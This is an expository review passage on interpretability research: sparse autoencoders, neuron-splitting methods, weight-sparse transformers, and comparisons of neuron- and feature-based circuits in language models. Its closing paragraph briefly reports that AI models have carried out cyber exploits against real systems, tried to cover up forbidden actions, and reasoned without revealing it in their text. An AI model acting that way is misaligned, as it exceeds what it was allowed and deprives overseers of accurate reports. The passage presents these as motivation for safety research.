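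Shi and colleagues describe a case like this that Chanin and colleagues found in Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. One feature is generally good at detecting words beginning with S but does not activate on "short", where a feature for that word activates instead. Removing the word feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other feature had little effect. Across many autoencoders, the average absorption rate reached about 35 per cent, although this figure depends on thresholds set by hand and on a single spelling task. The rate increased with the number of features and their sparsity. This complicates Gorton's result, because the stronger penalty that cleaned up the double-curve neuron can distort features elsewhere.

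An autoencoder with too few features has the opposite fault of merging features that tend to occur together, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. So there may be no size at which it learns every feature correctly. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to applying the penalty to each input separately. It adds a term that encourages the autoencoder to choose features consistently across a batch, and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality.

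The most serious doubt is whether the learned features belong to the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct sparsity and number of features. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common features.

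The researchers then compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could learn less, this time on real language models. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained version, and it performed equally well when they used features to edit facts in the model.

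This result is less damaging than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves a good deal of room for learning. A direction can turn by 37 degrees, enough to raise its cosine with a feature from about 0 to 0.6, which is far above chance in a space of 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B. Freezing the directions completely is a stricter test. It lowered the score for editing facts from over 0.7 to about 0.6 and, in one design, the explained variance from 85 to 58 per cent. Yet the frozen autoencoders, which could still learn when each feature should be active, matched the fully trained ones at picking out concepts such as sentiment with a single feature. Success on that test is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

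Bricken and colleagues ran a different control, and its results support the view that some of the structure comes from the network. They shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

### Splitting one neuron at a time

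Another way to unfold a network is to leave the layer as it is and sort each neuron's activations by their causes. If a neuron responds to dogs and to mazes, different neurons in the layer below probably drive the two responses. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *PURE* to split neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNets, a family of image classifiers. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most strongly. For each image, they estimated each lower neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by how strongly a small change in that activation affected the neuron being split. They then grouped images with similar contributions and treated each group as a "virtual" neuron.

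One neuron's images split cleanly into shaggy dogs and mazes. Dreyer and colleagues judged the groups overall using CLIP, a network that represents similar images as nearby points. Images within a group were closer together, and the groups further apart, than when images were grouped by the activations of the neuron's own layer.

No people rated the results, and CLIP can separate images that differ in appearance but not in meaning. Neuron 271 of ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and the blades of toy windmills. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, which makes a neuron with one function look polysemantic. The grouping method always returns as many groups as the user requests, even for a monosemantic neuron. When given only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, it cannot reveal a second meaning that activates the neuron weakly.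 Within these limits, the mixing looked milder than in Bricken and colleagues' language model. Only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in this layer of ResNet-50 became much more coherent when split, and Dreyer and colleagues judged most to be fairly monosemantic.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) turns these virtual neurons into real ones. It chooses the number of groups from the data and gives each group its own subunit. If a lower neuron contributes mainly to one group, that group's subunit receives all of the lower neuron's weight. Otherwise the subunits share the weight equally. The shares always add up to the original weight, so the subunits' activations add up to the original activation before any cut-off at zero, and the network's output does not change.

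They compared this with sparse autoencoders on the last layer of DINOv2, a large image model. Coherence in the table measures the similarity, in the model's own representations, between the images that most activate a unit.

| Units | Coherence | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 84.3% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 84.3% |
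| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 82.9% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 84.3% |

The standard autoencoder, which Bricken and colleagues used, did worse here than the original neurons on both accuracy and coherence. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, preserved accuracy almost perfectly but produced units less coherent than the neurons. The matching pursuit version, which picks features one after another, lost 1.4 points of accuracy but produced much more coherent units. Bağcı and colleagues ran all the comparisons themselves, and coherence is only a proxy for having one meaning, but the results show that accuracy and coherence depend heavily on the type of autoencoder.

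These splitting methods only partly help us read circuits. DUNE separates a neuron's incoming weights, so we can see which lower neurons detect cats and which detect cars. But it adds the subunits' activations together before they reach the next layer, so all of a neuron's subunits have the same outgoing weights. In the earlier example, the weight of +0.8 to a neuron for living rooms and streets would still apply to both cats and cars, and we would still have to check whether other neurons cancel it. Sparse autoencoders can handle this better because a feature's direction includes all the neurons that carry it, so summing their contributions accounts for any cancellation between them. DUNE also treats each neuron separately, so subunits from different neurons may represent the same concept.

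### Training networks that mix less

The alternative is to prevent the mixing during training. Elhage and colleagues tried this in 2022 with softmax linear units, the activation function that made more neurons quickly interpretable. It multiplies each neuron's input by that input's softmax value. These values are positive, grow steeply with the input, and add up to 1 across the layer. In a layer of two neurons, inputs of 4 and 1 would produce outputs of about 3.8 and 0.05. If both inputs were 4, each neuron would produce only 2. This discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons. However, the researchers had to add a step that rescales the activations to keep the model's performance, and they suspected that this step enlarged small activations that still carried some features.

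Bricken and colleagues later tried the extreme case, training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A simple example shows why. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and has to predict the next token from four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model predicts that case perfectly and has to guess among three tokens in the rest, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two contexts, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make language models fully monosemantic, which was one reason they turned to autoencoders.

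In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead. They trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every weight matrix and set the others to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others, and there are far fewer weights to interpret.

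They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Removing only a task's circuit from the model badly damaged performance on that task.

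The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. An early layer computes two numbers from the opening quotation mark. The first is positive for single and double quotes, and the second is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. A later component uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Both numbers respond to both kinds of quote, like the pair x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ in the earlier example of mixing without superposition. The mixture is easy to interpret here because the numbers represent two natural distinctions, whether something is a quote and which kind it is.

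Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Few explanations of a network's internals have correctly predicted an error that nobody had noticed.

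However, Gao and colleagues chose three seemingly simple circuits to examine by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. Some units in the string circuit also respond to other things in the training data. In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several units that also do other work, though much less than in ordinary models. The team suggests that a little superposition may be useful to the model, or that their models are still too narrow, with thousands of units per layer compared with millions in large autoencoders.

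The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match an ordinary model's ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser worsens the model's predictions, though a larger model can make up for this. Gao and colleagues also had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce or fully explain the most capable models. To work around these limits, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks translating between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

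## Circuits built from neurons compared with circuits built from learned features

Weight-sparse models have small circuits, but researchers have to train a new model to get them. To explain existing models, researchers have mostly traced circuits through large components or learned features. According to Arora and colleagues, these researchers chose those units because they believed neurons were uninterpretable. Few of them had checked how much the features helped.

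### How features replaced neurons

Marks and colleagues built sparse feature circuits. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder expresses the activations as a sum of features plus an error term, which contains whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Including the error term keeps the model's answers the same. An experimenter can set one feature to zero, leave the error term unchanged and see how the answer changes. The features that affect the answer most become the nodes of the circuit.

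A transcoder imitates an MLP layer's computation instead of describing its activations. It takes the layer's input and learns to produce the same output using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from one direction and writes to another. The strength of the direct connection between two features is the dot product of the earlier feature's writing direction and the later feature's reading direction, and it is the same for every input. Transcoders could therefore make connection weights interpretable, which polysemantic neurons seemed to rule out. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to all later layers, so a circuit needs fewer features that only pass information along.

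In 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to study how a language model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Dallas, for Texas and for saying "Austin", which suggests that the model identifies the state as a step towards naming the capital. However, Arora and colleagues point out that the team did not report results from applying the same tracing method to the model's own neurons. Without that comparison, nobody could tell how much the transcoders had contributed.

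### Scoring a circuit

Comparing circuits requires a score. Suppose a model has read "The secretaries near the cars". It should prefer "have" to "has" as the next word, and m is the model's score for "have" minus its score for "has". Write m(M) for the value in the whole model and m(∅) for the value when every candidate unit is fixed at its average activation. If only the units outside the circuit are fixed, the value is m(C), and if only the circuit's own units are fixed, it is m(C̄). Arora and colleagues use two measures from earlier work:

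faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. For example, if m is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything fixed, 3.6 with only the circuit working and 0.2 with only the circuit fixed, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05. Both measures are necessary because a model may have two mechanisms that can each perform the task. A circuit containing just one of them would be faithful, but fixing it would change little, so its completeness would be close to 1.

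### Two hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues ran the missing comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model from Meta. They used four sets of sentences that test subject-verb agreement. For each set, they chose circuits using 300 sentence pairs, each with one singular-subject and one plural-subject sentence, and scored the circuits on 40 new pairs.

An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, multiplies them by a matrix and adds the result to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Earlier comparisons had treated the 4,096 numbers in that result as the neurons. Arora and colleagues' first change was to use the activations themselves, of which each layer has 14,336. The resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller for similar scores.

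One active neuron can slightly change all 4,096 outputs, so a circuit that needs one neuron may need a great many outputs. The outputs also lack the separate activation function that makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons.

The other change was to rank the neurons with RelP instead of the usual method, integrated gradients. Integrated gradients multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair by the effect that a small change in activation would have on m. Since that effect can vary between the two activations, the method averages it over several points, ten in this case. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the network's calculation as constants for a given sentence, so it needs only one calculation. In Llama, a neuron's activation is a product, h = ab, and both factors depend on the layer's input. Crediting the input with its full effect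 through each factor would give 2ab, twice the activation, so RelP halves the credit.

With RelP, circuits of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, similar to circuits of sparse autoencoder features. If anything, the scoring favoured the autoencoders, because circuits could include their error terms as extra nodes even though nobody can interpret them. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, circuits of neurons were again far smaller than circuits of outputs, and close in size to circuits of features.

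A circuit needs connections as well as neurons, because the connections are supposed to explain how the neurons work together. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and kept only the strongest connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections to raise faithfulness above 80 per cent, which is too many for a person to read. The circuits are therefore sparse in neurons but not in connections.

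These connections are estimates of how much one neuron contributes to another on a particular input, so they are not weights either. Using them avoids the problem of one weight standing for 25 connections, but the resulting circuit explains only the inputs it was traced on, just as a reading of neuron 4e:55 based only on pictures of cats would explain only its response to those pictures.

### The Texas circuit in neurons

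Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, as one of 50 questions about state capitals. They removed 12 neurons by hand because these were active in every circuit, then found 257 others that each contributed at least 0.5 per cent of the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the categories in the transcoder study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

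Each group was tested by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, in ways that fitted their labels. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

The hand selection makes the circuit look tidier than it is. It omits the other 234 neurons, which also made sizeable contributions, and choosing neurons for their meaningful descriptions guarantees a meaningful result. Some of the labels are also imprecise. The descriptions of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group mainly mention Houston and various places in Texas, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

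Arora and colleagues found stronger evidence in a test on all 50 questions. They scaled the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23, the most important "say a capital" neuron, between zero and twice its normal value. For most of the questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This neuron therefore plays a consistent and understandable part in the task, and finding it did not require training an autoencoder.

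Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways of grouping and describing neurons, and have since built an automated system intended to do both.

### Few neurons, several meanings

Faithfulness and completeness measure what neurons do on the sentences of one task. On sentences about secretaries and managers, a neuron that responds to both plural subjects and chess openings would score the same as one that responds only to plural subjects. A circuit of 200 such polysemantic neurons would still be sparse.

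Some neurons in the agreement circuits appear to be polysemantic. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 activates negatively on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are less clear, but seem to mark plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Llama's neurons can have positive or negative activations, whereas InceptionV1's cut off negative values and so could not respond in this way. Arora and colleagues therefore use two descriptions for each neuron, one for positive and one for negative activations.

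Describing a neuron's positive and negative activations separately is reasonable, since a reader can tell from the sign which description applies. But it makes neurons look less polysemantic than they are under the usual definition, which counts everything a neuron responds to. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the running total, so its positive and negative meanings always push the model in opposite directions. This is the arrangement x₁ − x₂ from the toy models of superposition. It might be harmless, or even useful, if the two meanings are natural opposites, but it isn't obvious that English plural subjects and Spanish verbs are.

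Arora and colleagues asked the chat model to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one for each digit. The negative side of neuron 10677 in layer 21 picks out sums ending in 1 almost perfectly. But its automatic description, which is based on ordinary text, is about the word "and" before lists, so it misses the neuron's role in arithmetic.

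Other mismatches may arise because the description misses a single property that the neuron responds to. One neuron contributes when the tens digit of the answer is 6, and its description is about Lyndon Johnson, who was president for much of the 1960s. Another picks out sums ending in 7, and its description mentions years such as 2017. Both may respond to a digit in a certain place, whether in a date or a sum. They would then look polysemantic only until someone noticed the common property, as with the InceptionV1 neuron that turned out to detect the tops of cups.

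Researchers can also look for a common property in a neuron's effects on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for unrelated prompts about the man credited with one of the Gospels. In the paper's sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

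If that is right, the neuron's outgoing connections are much easier to read than the 25-connection argument implies, because a later neuron receives "John" either way. The incoming connections, however, still mix passwords with the Gospels. The result also depends on how well the researchers' tool translates a neuron's output into concepts. In a second post, Shone and Dunlap report that steering models with neurons works about as well as using trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

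In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. Cammarata and Olah found the circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car from the combination. The essay also describes a version of InceptionV1 with a more modern architecture but the same size and training data. It reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's. If other people judge the neurons the same way, a shortage of neurons cannot have been the main reason features were mixed in the original's last layer.

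Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. This is a far better result than Bricken and colleagues got for neurons, but their model was tiny and their test weighted weak and strong activations equally. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing.

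*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, Goodfire, offers more systematic support. It reports that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions fit them and predict when they fire. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) highlights one of its results, that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that meanings that activate a neuron weakly may matter little on ordinary text. The same post notes that interpretability is supposed to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A small average increase in loss does not rule out that weak activations matter in those situations.

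### Different examples, different neurons

A circuit is supposed to explain a task, so most of its units should recur across examples of that task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on five models with two to four billion parameters, using 1,000 examples of each of six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two people receives an object, multiple-choice questions about colours, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

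For each example, the researchers took the 10 per cent of units that contributed most to the answer, and they defined a task's circuit as the units that made this group in at least half of its examples. They then measured what share of each example's top units belonged to the task's circuit. To test whether circuits were specific to their tasks, they set each one to zero and compared the loss of accuracy on its own task with the average loss from removing the other five circuits. They did this for single neurons and for large components, meaning whole MLP layers and attention heads (the parts that move information between words).

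| Units | Ranking method | Median share of an example's units in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large components | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Large components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Large components recur, but unlike neurons, they do not distinguish one task from another. Few neurons recur, but removing those few usually lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of other neurons. The exceptions were Boolean logic, where most of the models were not much better than chance to begin with, and the two-person task, where accuracy did not change.

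Li and Subramani offer several explanations for the overlap between large components, including polysemanticity. If an MLP layer holds more features than it has neurons, two tasks can use different features and still need the same layer. Alternatively, MLP layers may do general work that every task requires, such as storing knowledge. Or the model may reuse the same procedures for different tasks, in which case the overlap reflects how the model works rather than a flaw in the method. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

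The low recurrence of neurons is harder to explain by polysemanticity alone. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoder features, which should recur much more often than neurons if polysemantic neurons were the main problem. On average, 17.3 per cent of an example's features belonged to the task circuit, compared with 9.4 per cent of its neurons. Most of the difference came from addition, where the share was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons. Without addition, the averages are about 13 per cent for features and 10 per cent for neurons. The feature circuits were also no more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than removing another task's circuit, and the gap was 28.3 per cent of the model's original accuracy for features and 29.7 per cent for neurons.

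The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size, with 226 features on average against 2,242 neurons, partly because of how the components were selected. Li and Subramani took the top 10 per cent of all neurons, but the top 10 per cent of only those features whose activation differed between an example and an altered version of it, which is a much smaller pool. The experiment was also an imperfect test of features. In one layer the autoencoder left 53 per cent of the variance unexplained, and whatever the error term contained stayed in place when they removed features.

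Some examples may need different units from others. In the two-person task, one example might name Bilbo and Frodo and the next might name other people. Li and Subramani conclude that the features shared across examples represent the sentence template, while those that select the right name vary. Recurrence would then be low even if every unit had a single meaning.

The size of the circuits may also partly explain why neurons recur less than large components. A circuit with 10 per cent of Gemma-2-2B's neurons has almost 24,000 of them, far more than the 200 that were enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama. Many of the lower-ranked neurons may be there by chance, which would reduce the share that recurs. However, neurons also recurred much less than large components in the smallest circuits tested, which had 1 per cent of units. The agreement circuits seem stable, because Arora and colleagues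 chose them on one set of sentences and they worked on another, but those sentences follow a few fixed patterns.

Which neurons end up in a circuit also depends on the ranking method. For the same task and model, integrated gradients and RelP produced neuron circuits with an average overlap of 0.16, measured as the number of neurons the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. Explanations based on the two circuits may therefore look quite different, even though both circuits pass the same kind of test.

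### Two laboratories change course

During this dispute, two of the laboratories that had done most to develop circuit analysis moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now work on problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, choosing those where their skills give them an advantage.

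Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand a model's mechanisms by breaking the model into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

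Several of the reasons come from the needs of safety work and would apply even if every neuron had one meaning. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text may no longer reveal what they are doing. They have also carried out cyber exploits against real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.
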